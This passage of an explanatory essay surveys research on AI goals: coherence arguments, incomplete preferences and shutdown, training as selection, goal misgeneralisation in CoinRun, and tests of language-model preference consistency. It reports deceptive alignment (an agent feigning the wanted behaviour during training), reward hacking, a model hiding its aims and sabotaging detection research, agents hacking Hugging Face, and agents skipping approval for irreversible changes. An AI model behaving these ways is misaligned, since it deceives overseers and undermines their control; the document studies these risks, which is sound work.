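The agent refuses both, so nothing changes. Accepting both whenever they came up would have been better on both counts, reducing waiting by an average of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 hour a day and increasing rest by an hour a day. An agent that treated an hour of waiting as equal to an hour of rest would have accepted both swaps without special planning. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to adopt some exchange rate of this kind and keep to it.

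Thornley replied that the argument depends on how the agent handles its gaps. The agent in the argument refuses every change that is worse by one of its standards, and considers only one change at a time. An agent with the same gaps could compare whole plans instead. It would see that accepting both swaps is better than refusing both, and could accept both without deciding how much rest an hour of waiting is worth.

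This seems right, but the agent then has to plan a long way ahead. Suppose it plans one day at a time, and is willing to accept only swap 1 on Monday and only swap 2 on Tuesday. Each day's plan is reasonable, since no other plan for that day is better for both waiting and rest. But over the two days, waiting falls and rest rises by an average of one hour each, when accepting both swaps would have changed each by two hours. The longer the agent has to work with the same two quantities, the more it must act as if it had an exchange rate. It can more easily keep gaps between things it seldom has to trade against each other, such as eggs and albums.

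### The price of consistency

Even if every departure from the axioms exposed an agent to some loss, the agent would still have to decide whether avoiding the loss was worth the trouble. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the philosopher Adam Bales argued in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. For example, suppose an agent has an inconsistency that traders exploit twice a year, and it loses £25 each time. If finding and removing the inconsistency costs £1,000 in computing, the repair will take 20 years to pay for itself. Omohundro had allowed for this in principle, but if such cases are common, step 2 is false for many capable agents.

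Maximising expected utility can take a very large amount of computation. Suppose an agent has to decide which of 30 jobs to accept. If the value of each job doesn't depend on the others, it can make 30 separate decisions. If the jobs interact, because some share equipment and others get in each other's way, it may have to compare 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Ten more jobs would multiply that by 1,024. Clever methods can often avoid checking every combination, but not always. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Camara (2022), who showed that an agent can work out choices that obey the axioms in a reasonable time for some simple kinds of utility function, but not for a large class of others.

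An agent with one of these harder utility functions can look for a good combination of jobs by rough methods and accept that its choices will sometimes conflict. Or it can obey the axioms exactly by using a simpler utility function, for instance one that ignores the interactions between jobs. Its choices will then be consistent, but the combinations it picks may be far worse by its original utility function. An agent that cares about results should therefore often prefer the rough methods, even though they make it inconsistent. Step 2 assumes that greater capability removes inconsistency, which is plausible when a mistake worsens the agent's results and is easy to fix. But a more capable agent will also take on harder problems, where perfect consistency may again be out of reach.

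Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that we might not want machines to have complete preferences. People have several values, and often no settled way to weigh one against another. Someone choosing between careers in medicine and music may not have decided how they compare. An AI adviser that has to rank them will reliably steer her towards one before she has formed the preference it is supposed to serve.

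They also worried about assistants that work on many tasks. Suppose an assistant earns an average reward of 0.9 for summarising emails and 0.5 for repairing old software, and its utility is the total over all its tasks. It then gains 0.4 on average each time it persuades someone to ask for a summary instead of a repair. It has this incentive even though each instruction has its own reward function, because adding the rewards together ranks every possible sequence of instructions against every other.

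Their remedy is to leave gaps in the assistant's preferences on purpose. The assistant would have complete preferences about how to carry out a given sequence of instructions, but no preference between different sequences. It would do a repair as well as it could, but would have no reason to try to get email tasks instead. Thornley had made a similar proposal about shutdown, which in effect changes the task to one that never earns any reward. An assistant with a gap between running for a short time and running for a long time would not give up anything to keep itself running.

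Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build preferences with such gaps into large systems. The hospital's scheduling agent suggests another difficulty. An assistant that repeatedly has to trade success at one task for success at another may do better by its own standards if it adopts an exchange rate between them, which would again give it a reason to angle for emails. Developers who build an agent with gaps in its preferences will have to check that the gaps remain after it has learned to plan.

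### Where the pressure comes from

By 2026 the more careful writers on both sides were making modest claims. Levine writes that competition "may" over time select for agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective, "even if they were not designed that way". He also calls the economic picture's assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback. On the sceptical side, a post from May 2026 is titled *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, which leaves open whether something else might prove it.

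How strongly competition selects for consistency depends on who is competing and how. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Laibson and Yariv (2007) on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences violate expected utility theory. For example, rival traders could undercut each other. If one head of department charges Mr S. $25 for every change of job, another can charge him $5, and the profit from exploiting him shrinks towards zero. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite von Widekind (2008), who found that preferences that violate the theory can be stable under evolution. So an agent can survive among competitors for a long time without becoming a maximiser, particularly if nobody gains much by exploiting its inconsistencies.

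Training may discourage inconsistency more strongly than competition does. Developers train many AI agents by scoring results, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof is correct. An agent that goes round in circles takes longer and scores lower, so training will tend to remove the habit. This holds even if the agent's behaviour fits one of Shah's functions over whole histories, because a consistent preference for circling would still earn a poor score. This is a good reason to expect trained agents to care about outcomes, the premise that the coherence argument lacked. But it depends on facts about how people build agents, as Shah said it would have to, and it applies only to inconsistencies that lower scores during training.

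Agents can also pursue a goal together even if nobody has shown that their preferences are complete. Levine's example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal. Knowing the goal helped to predict their next move, but asking how they ranked every other outcome would not have helped, and they may have had no such ranking. Nobody could have inferred the goal from the reward used in training either, because, as Levine notes, agents trained to maximise a reward often do not end up seeking it.

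## Training as selection: the evolutionary model of AI goals since 2019

Reward plays much the same role in training as fitness does in evolution. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training changes these weights in many small steps, and nobody writes a goal into them, just as nobody writes one into a bird's genes. In the first stage of training a language model, each step makes the network slightly better at predicting the next word in human-written text. In reinforcement learning, the method used to train the hospital's coding agent, each step makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

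For a very simple learner, the resemblance is exact. Suppose a robot at a fork turns right with probability p. After a right turn that earns a reward r, p rises by r(1 − p), and after a left turn that earns r, it falls by rp. The average change in p is then

p × (reward for turning right − average reward).

If p is 0.5, right turns earn 0.2 and left turns earn 0.1, the average change in p is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.15) = 0.025. Biologists use the same formula, called the replicator equation, for one type's share of a population, with growth rates in place of rewards. Börgers and Sarin worked out the connection in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997). The formula depends only on what the robot does and what it earns, so it is the same whether the robot likes the right-hand path, smells cheese there or wants the reward. Large networks learn by more complicated rules, but they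 share this feature.

### Selected for one thing, pursuing another

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguished the purpose for which someone selects a system from any goal the system itself pursues. A bottle cap has a purpose, because its designer chose a shape that keeps water in, but it pursues no goal. They used "optimiser" only for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. Training is such a search through possible weights, and it might find a network that also searches. There would then be two objectives, one that developers use to score the network and one that the network uses to score its plans.

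The two can differ because training scores the network by its outputs. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It would earn the same reward there whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might go to either.

Sometimes the training data contain evidence about which goal is intended, but that evidence does not affect the score. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward depends on the lamp. The delay is evidence that the reward is for the light rather than the button press. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so reward alone does not favour either.

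Hubinger and colleagues compared this with human evolution, which left people caring about proxies such as food, company and sex instead of inclusive fitness. One reason to expect proxy goals is that they require less calculation. A child who dislikes pain already has a reason to avoid stubbing its toe. If it cared only about spreading its genes, it would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. In a more complex environment, proxies save more calculation and there are more of them to choose from. Hubinger and colleagues offered evolution only as an "evocative analogy" and did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

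### Three explanations of one record

If the coding agent sold to the hospital did very well in training, its goal may be reward, a proxy such as passing tests, or a collection of proxies, each suited to one kind of job. It may also have some other goal, and do well because a good record helps it achieve that goal.

Hubinger and colleagues called the third possibility deceptive alignment and illustrated it with a small grid. Developers want an agent to go to corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as many times as possible. It will run five times. The first two runs are training, and the developers will correct it only during those. If it goes to B during training, they will change its goal to A, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it can reach B in the remaining three.

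This strategy makes sense only if the agent's goal extends beyond the current run, the agent understands that training is selecting it for something and has some idea what, and it expects the threat of correction to end. Hubinger and colleagues stressed that showing these conditions are possible does not show they are likely.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris gave the general principle that we should expect an AI to have motivations that lead it to behave in ways that get those motivations selected. This principle covers all three explanations, which fit the training record equally well but make different predictions once conditions change.

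| Change in conditions | Agent that wants reward | Agent that wants passing tests | Agent that wants something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no tests, and a person scores the work | Tries to please the scorer | Writes tests it can easily pass | Tries to please the scorer while the score affects its future |
| Developers credibly offer a high reward for bad behaviour, which they will then train away | Takes the reward | Ignores the offer unless it involves tests | Refuses, to avoid being changed |
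| The agent is sure that nobody will score or change it again | Has no reward left to seek, so is hard to predict | Goes on trying to pass tests | Pursues its own goal, and probably seeks power |

Developers can run the offer in the second row as an experiment. It works only if the agent believes the developers, because an agent that suspects a trick may refuse the reward regardless of its goals.

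We might also try to judge in advance which explanation is most likely. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a vast number of long-term goals would give an agent a reason to perform well in training, which favours the third explanation. But an agent that must reason from a distant goal to the need for a good score is slower than one that simply wants the score, and a collection of habits may be faster still. Habits, however, do badly when training brings a new kind of task. Nobody knows how much weight to give each consideration. Levine writes that a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance.

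### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that the first explanation confuses what reward does to an agent with what the agent wants. That explanation can seem obvious because textbooks describe reinforcement learning as maximising reward. Turner used "optimises reward" to describe an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

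His example was eating pizza with friends. The taste causes a reward signal in your brain, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to it, such as noticing that the shop was near and taking out your wallet. The signal doesn't strengthen thoughts about reward if you weren't having any.

Turner then imagined someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later, the robot learns how the button works and could press it itself. But doing so would train it to press buttons, and it would stop putting rubbish in bins, which it has come to care about. Omohundro thought an agent would protect its goal from change, and Turner used the same reasoning to explain why an agent might leave its own reward button alone.

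One argument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so the surviving agents should want reward. Turner answered that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that evolved organisms want inclusive fitness. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns a reward only at the exit of a maze and the exit is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the exit and for reaching red things.

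The writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. For example, a program can predict the reward from each possible plan and carry out the plan with the highest predicted total. Turner later added a note saying that his essay was about a family of methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having it plan in this way.

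Turner's essay also left open what has since become the usual case, in which developers train a network on human text before using reinforcement learning. Unlike a laboratory rat, a language model can know about the kind of training it will undergo, because it has read about reward functions, graders and AI systems that cheat. From the start of reinforcement learning, it can therefore reason about what a grader will reward, and if that reasoning leads to high scores, training can strengthen it. Turner's argument still shows that a network need not adopt reward as its goal, but it is weaker evidence that a language model will not do so.

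### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments designed to produce an agent that kept its skills in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal there. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

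The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. If the agent had lacked skill, it would have died or gotten stuck.

"Go to the end" could still mean that the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The training method also included a second component that estimated how much reward to expect from each situation, and its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. A single reward had therefore led two parts of one system to learn different proxies for the coin.

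In another of their experiments, an agent trained to reach yellow lines had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so we can infer the network's own bias from this choice, much as we can infer what male beetles look for from their attempts to mate with bottles.

The agents went for the coin much more often when the researchers placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that let an agent learn to collect the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels without reward information. These remedies are encouraging, but the researchers already knew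 that the coin's position was the problem. A developer who doesn't know which proxy an agent has learned has to guess what to vary.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments did not show that the agent searched through plans for ways to move right. Moving right could be a habit. The experiments therefore support the claim that trained behaviour can carry over to new settings when the intended goal doesn't, but not the claim that training produces optimisers with goals of their own.

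### Language models that learned to cheat

The coin-hunting agent had learned only its game. In language models, a habit that training rewards in one context can affect behaviour in seemingly unrelated ones.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. They began with a model trained on text and used either made-up documents or its instructions to teach it about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program with a signal of success before the tests could fail. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these tricks worked on them, and it learned to cheat.

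The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide its real aims about half the time. When they asked it to help with code for research on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations but not in agentic tasks.

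A proxy goal of passing tests explains the cheating and might explain the sabotage, since better detection would make cheating harder, but it does not easily explain the rest. The researchers suggested that the model had learned from human writing to connect cheating with other bad conduct, so training it to cheat also made it more like a generally dishonest character. To test this, they added a line to the model's instructions during training that presented the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

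This is hard to fit into a purely evolutionary account. The same tricks earned the same rewards in both versions, so we could not have predicted how the model would behave elsewhere just from what training selected for. We also needed to know what the model had learned about cheating and whether its instructions implied that cheating was wrong. A beetle differs from the model in this respect, because explaining to it that bottles are acceptable would not change its later behaviour.

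The experiment shows only what can happen, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks worked. Reasoning about hidden aims also doesn't show that the model had a lasting goal. Mallen and Shlegeris warn against assuming that an AI that schemes has the same long-term goal in every context. They mention an older model that schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and to avoid harm in others.

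In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues came closer to testing whether models pursue high scores as a goal. They trained GPT-4.1 and other models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as writing poems to satisfy a crude grading rule. The trained models then tended to choose less knowledgeable graders, and when allowed to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high scores. Learning a few tricks for poems would not explain this behavior. But the models had copied examples of cheating rather than discovering it through reward, so they may have learned to act like someone who games tests.

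### How far does the comparison with evolution hold?

Natural selection depends on random mutations, most of which are useless or harmful. Training usually works by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score and adjusts all the weights together. This makes training much more efficient, but the calculation uses only the score, so as long as every door in the maze is red, gradient descent does not move the agent from wanting red things towards wanting doors.

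Developers can also examine an agent and retrain it, which natural selection cannot do. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that this makes it harder for an unwanted motivation to persist, because the behaviour that earns the most reward in training may look bad in later tests. An agent that always pursued reward would probably fail those tests, and the developers would retrain or discard it. But repeated testing is also a form of selection, and it can favour an agent that recognises when it is being tested as well as an agent that behaves well.

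Quintin Pope (2023) raised a more fundamental objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow and methods for controlling it stop working. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew very quickly once we had culture, and that we never adopted genetic fitness as our goal.

Pope replied that evolution shaped genes, which set up brains that then learned for themselves, rather than training our brains directly. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step evolution takes. Most of what a person learns is then lost when they die. Progress became far faster once people could pass on knowledge through culture, but AI developers do not waste learning on this scale, so Pope did not expect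 a similar jump in AI.

He also denied that people who use contraception are like an agent moved from its training levels to new ones. He argued that they learned their values from birth in the modern world, not on the savannah, so they are a new training run with the same starting design. A reader's summary posted under Pope's earlier essay *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* adds that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so evolution could not make them want it, whereas language models learn about human values during training.

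Pope illustrated how little we can learn from a process with different causes by imagining a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other manufacturers have no reason to expect theirs to. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from a past case, because we nearly always know of some mechanism that doesn't apply directly to AI. A reply in the discussion that followed defended the analogy as an example of two cases that look alike but have completely different causes.

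The dispute is about which causes matter. Evolution and training both favour some behaviours over others, but neither can directly set what an agent wants, and Hubinger and colleagues used this similarity to explain proxy goals. But human contraception also depends on features that training lacks, such as the long period of learning between one evolutionary step and the next. So evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that wants another, but it is weak evidence of how often this will happen in AI or how much an AI's goals will differ from what it was selected for. CoinRun is better evidence, because the researchers trained a network and then moved that same network to new levels.

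Others question whether evolution failed at all. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* infers that if the comparison between evolution and AI training holds, AIs should mostly do what training selected them to do. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, one speaker says that people constantly train networks for specific tasks and get what they trained for.

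That is true, and it was true of CoinRun as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level. The human population can also grow while many people choose to have no children. A good average may not be enough for a developer, because a single agent that controls something important could do great damage in the rare case where pursuing its proxy does not serve the intended goal.

### Selection among AI systems

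Selection can also act on finished systems, as companies buy some, copy them and abandon others. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this could be dangerous even if nobody intends harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) restates the argument. Natural selection needs variation, traits that carry over between generations, and differences in how widely the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because they differ from one another, developers build new ones from the designs and data of old ones, and some win more users than others.

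Suppose two scheduling agents start with equal numbers of customers. One asks the staff before making an irreversible change, and the other saves time by going ahead without asking. The first gains 10 per cent more customers every quarter and the second gains 20 per cent. After five years, the first has about 6.7 times its original number of customers and the second about 38 times, so the agent that doesn't ask has 85 per cent of the market. This can happen without either agent wanting customers or power, or changing during those five years.

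Hendrycks and his colleagues conclude that selection will often favour "selfish" traits, meaning traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can have such a trait without any selfish motive. For example, an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors counts as selfish if those successors happen to be harder for humans to understand.

However, people do much of the selecting, and they can select for obedience, as dog breeders have done for centuries. If an agent often cancels the wrong operation because it doesn't ask first, hospitals will stop buying it. Selection is more likely to work against people when the buyer benefits and someone else is harmed, or when the harm appears too late to affect what customers buy. A hospital might keep an agent that saves its managers an hour a day by making patients fill in more forms. Liability laws and safety standards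 can change which agent sells best, so the argument is stronger as a warning about unregulated competition than as a prediction about AI in general.

Hendrycks's argument concerns which agents become common, whereas the CoinRun experiment concerned what a particular agent had learned to pursue. A developer could train an agent that reliably asks before it acts and still lose most of its customers to a company whose agent does not.

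## Testing language models for consistent preferences, 2023 to 2026

A developer can study what an agent wants by offering it choices, as economists do with shoppers. Language models suit this test because a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions without the earlier ones affecting its later answers.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and three colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT to spend a series of budgets in decisions about risky investments, payments at different dates, sharing money with another person, and food. They then used Afriat's theorem to check whether its choices were consistent. GPT's choices were largely consistent in all four areas, and more so than those of people who took a parallel test. But its consistency depended on how the researchers worded the choices.

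A program can do well on a budget test even if its choices don't depend on what the goods are. If it always spends half its money on each of two goods, its choices will be perfectly consistent, because they maximise the product of the two quantities.

### From choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models about a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 510 short descriptions, including receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. Many later studies follow the same procedure. Researchers collect a model's choices between many pairs, find the utilities that best fit those choices, and test how well those utilities predict choices not used in the fitting.

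A model may answer the same question differently each time, so the fitted function has to give probabilities. In one common method, the Bradley–Terry model, each outcome gets a positive score, and the chance of choosing A over B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The logarithm of the score serves as the utility. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 75 per cent of the time. Scores of 12, 3 and 1 fit both results, since 12/(12 + 3) = 0.8 and 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. They also predict that it will choose A over C about 92 per cent of the time (12/13). If it chooses A over C only half the time, no scores fit all three results, and if it usually chooses C over A, its preferences form a cycle in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

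We also need to know how a model with no preferences would do. There are eight ways to answer the three questions about A, B and C, and two of them are cycles, so a model that answers at random will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A model that always picks the first option will do the same if the researchers shuffle the order of the options.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models made choices that fitted a utility function better and contained fewer cycles. Some fitted utilities were ones no developer would have intended, such as higher values for people of some nationalities than of others. If greater capability brings more consistent preferences, the economic model should describe future AI systems better than present ones, as Omohundro expected.

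### Cycles and the order of the options

The models in that study received nothing, whichever outcome they chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models act on their choices. The models chose between questions from the website Quora in some cases and between work assignments from GDPval, a collection that covers 44 occupations, in others. They then had to answer the question or start the assignment they had chosen.

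More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices. On the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's capability and how often its choices formed a cycle was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. But several models strongly favoured options in one position. When nothing else separated two work assignments, Llama 3.3 70B was about 257 times as likely to pick the first as the second. Leaving out the models with strong position biases weakened the correlation to −0.60 on the Quora questions and to −0.25 on the work assignments. Chance could easily produce the work-assignment result with only 13 models left.

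Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model whose choices depend on the order of the options is inconsistent whatever the cause. That describes the model's behaviour fairly, but when all 20 are included, much of the trend on the work assignments may come from weaker models picking by position rather than from stronger models having better-ordered preferences.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary. Before looking for cycles in the models' preferences, they asked each question twice, with the labels swapped, and averaged the results to cancel any constant bias towards one label. When they preferred A to B and B to C, eleven of the models also preferred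 A to C in at least 95.7 per cent of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent.

The correction mattered because nine of the twelve models assigned one label an average probability of at least 95 per cent when the two portfolios were identical.

Portfolios also make consistency fairly easy, since a simple formula can rank them. If μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent, Buchanan and Foster used the utility

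V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. Compare a portfolio that returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 and one that returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. Their utilities are 8 − 464β and 12 − 1,369β, so a model should take the riskier one if its β is below 4/905, or about 0.0044. Qwen 3 14B, with a β of 0.003, should take it, and GPT-4o, with 0.007, should not. All twelve models disliked risk to some degree.

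In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which was morally worse. Each story violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not hurting people physically. Each model saw six groups of stories, with each group shown in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. In 36 of these sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles.

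Wasson and colleagues regard this as weak evidence of a ranking, but it is far better than chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and a model choosing at random would produce a complete ranking only about once in 416 sets. However, reversing the order of the stories within each pair changed the result for 26 of the 30 combinations of a model and a group of stories. Grok, for example, put physical harm at the top of one ranking with one order and second from bottom with the other, and most of the other principles also moved from one end of the ranking to the other. If the principles keep the same order in every pair, a model that always picks the first story will even produce a complete ranking, which is no evidence of its values.

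Averaging can also create a ranking that was not there. Here is an invented example with two sets of choices:

| | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Chooses B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Chooses A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, the model usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the second, it usually prefers B to A, A to C and C to B. Both are cycles, but the averages across the two sets rank A above B and B above C. Similarly, when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 of its sets, four of the five models had a complete ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad.

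Averaging over two orders of the same pair, as with the portfolios, is a reasonable way to look for a preference despite a position bias. Averaging over different stories also assumes that the model ranks the principles the same way in each. Someone who asks a model for advice once will get its answer for one story and one order rather than an average.

### A third option, a better option and a price

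A utility function fitted to probabilities should tell us how strongly a model prefers one thing to another, as well as which it prefers. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the other two. Under the constant-ratio rule, which hummingbirds broke when a decoy flower appeared, this should not change the odds between the original two. If the odds change by a factor of k, where k is at least 1, the score is

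2 / (1 + k).

A model whose odds stay the same scores 1. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4. To score about 0.122 on a single comparison, a model's odds have to change roughly fifteenfold, for example from 2:1 to 30:1. In that example, the model would still prefer the same portfolio, but its measured preference would be much stronger.

However, the score penalizes decisive models. If a third option strengthens every preference by a tenth (measured by the logarithm of the odds), odds of 2 to 1 become 2.14 to 1, but odds of a million to 1 become about four million to 1. Gemma 4's choices were about forty times as sensitive to the same difference in utility as Llama 3.1 8B's, which probably explains part of the contrast between the two models.

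Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested how models' preferences change as an outcome gradually improves. They built 100 ladders, each with one of Mazeika and colleagues' descriptions in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A ladder might run from a village whose well is dry for most of the year to a village with clean water all year. They had models choose between each step and 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. As the well improves, a model should choose it over, say, a new bridge at least as often as before. A model that prefers the bridge to the better well, the better well to the worse one, and the worse well to the bridge has circular preferences.

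Each model produced 3,000 series of seven win rates. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the series never went down, although the models picked the better of two steps 97.3 per cent of the time when comparing them directly. Ajayi and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overstated how coherent models are.

The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in a series counts as a failure. Each series has six steps up, so if dips were independent, a model that avoided them at 11 steps out of 12 would pass (11/12)⁶, or 59 per cent, of the time. An average pass rate of 59.5 per cent can therefore come from preferences that mostly move in the right direction. For about 95 per cent of the series, knowing the step helped to predict choices left out of the fitting.

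The test is too lenient in one respect, because a flat series passes. A model that always chose the bridge would score 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but it also had notably flat win rates, and only 58 per cent of its series showed a reliable trend. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning scored 25.3 per cent, but 86 per cent of its series showed a reliable trend. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which model has more orderly preferences.

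A series that stayed flat at around 50 per cent could be evidence of a gap in the model's preferences, like the woman's gap between the egg and the wedding album. If the model had merely been indifferent, a slightly better well should have moved its choices away from 50 per cent. Most tests cannot detect such gaps because they force the model to choose. Buchanan and Foster included a test of completeness, but it only measured how reliably a model answered with one of the labels offered, which the woman could also do despite the gap in her preferences.

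Researchers can also ask models for amounts of money and check whether the amounts are consistent with one another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wanted and asked them to judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms on that person's behalf. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a morning flight that costs $350, and up to $300 for an evening flight that costs $280. The morning flight would leave her $50 better off, and the evening flight $20. If asked directly how much the evening price must change to make her indifferent between the two, the model should answer that it must fall by $30.

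The two methods often disagreed, and no single utility function could fit any of the six models' answers across all the groups of questions. Even the best-fitting function was typically wrong by 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. The two methods clearly favoured different offers in 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. A program that books travel from such answers could therefore choose a different flight if its designer phrased the question differently.

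Ford and colleagues assume that a dollar is worth the same to the traveller however much she spends, which may not be true. Someone with only $300 might say she would pay at most $300 for either of two hotel rooms, yet be willing to pay $100 extra for the better one when both cost $200. Her answers would fail the test even though her preferences are consistent. The researchers also had no human results for comparison, and people's answers about what they would pay are known to depend on how the question is worded.

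### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how close the choices were. When a model strongly prefers one outcome to another, it will choose that outcome every time, and almost any fitted utility function will predict this. Choices held back at random include many of these easy ones, so a utility function can predict over 90 per cent of them even if the model is inconsistent when the options are close. A ladder compares slightly different versions of an outcome, so small errors are more likely to show.

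Models did much better on the ladders about saving lives and species than on those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because models reproduce disagreements among the people whose writing they learned from. The explanation is plausible, but they had only four ladders on lives and species and three on personal freedom.

The apparent effect of capability may be due in part to whether a model can reason before answering. GPT-5.4 comes in three sizes, and the table shows the percentage of its series that never went down.

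| | Nano (smallest) | Mini | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 25.3 | 54.1 | 41.3 |
| With reasoning | 58.2 | 74.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning raised the score at every size, but the largest version never scored highest. Wang and colleagues found that models able to reason had much smaller position biases. Eight of the ten most capable models on their list could reason, compared with three of the other ten, so reasoning may partly explain their finding that more capable models had fewer preference cycles. Buchanan and Foster, like Wasson and colleagues, allowed no reasoning, so their results describe snap judgements.

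The hotel and flight questions differed from the rest because they were about someone else's preferences. A model could have perfectly consistent preferences of its own and still be bad at estimating what a traveller would pay.

### Preferences that nobody seems to have trained

Developers can deliberately train a preference into a model. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices came close to the target in each case. Wang and colleagues found other preferences that developers had no obvious reason to want.

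Researchers offered models two lists of exercises, one twice as long as the other. Models chose the shorter list more often when the exercises were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when they were creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference remained even when the exercises required equally long answers, and it was larger in more capable models. Companies sell these models partly to do tedious work, so they would gain nothing by training the models to avoid it.

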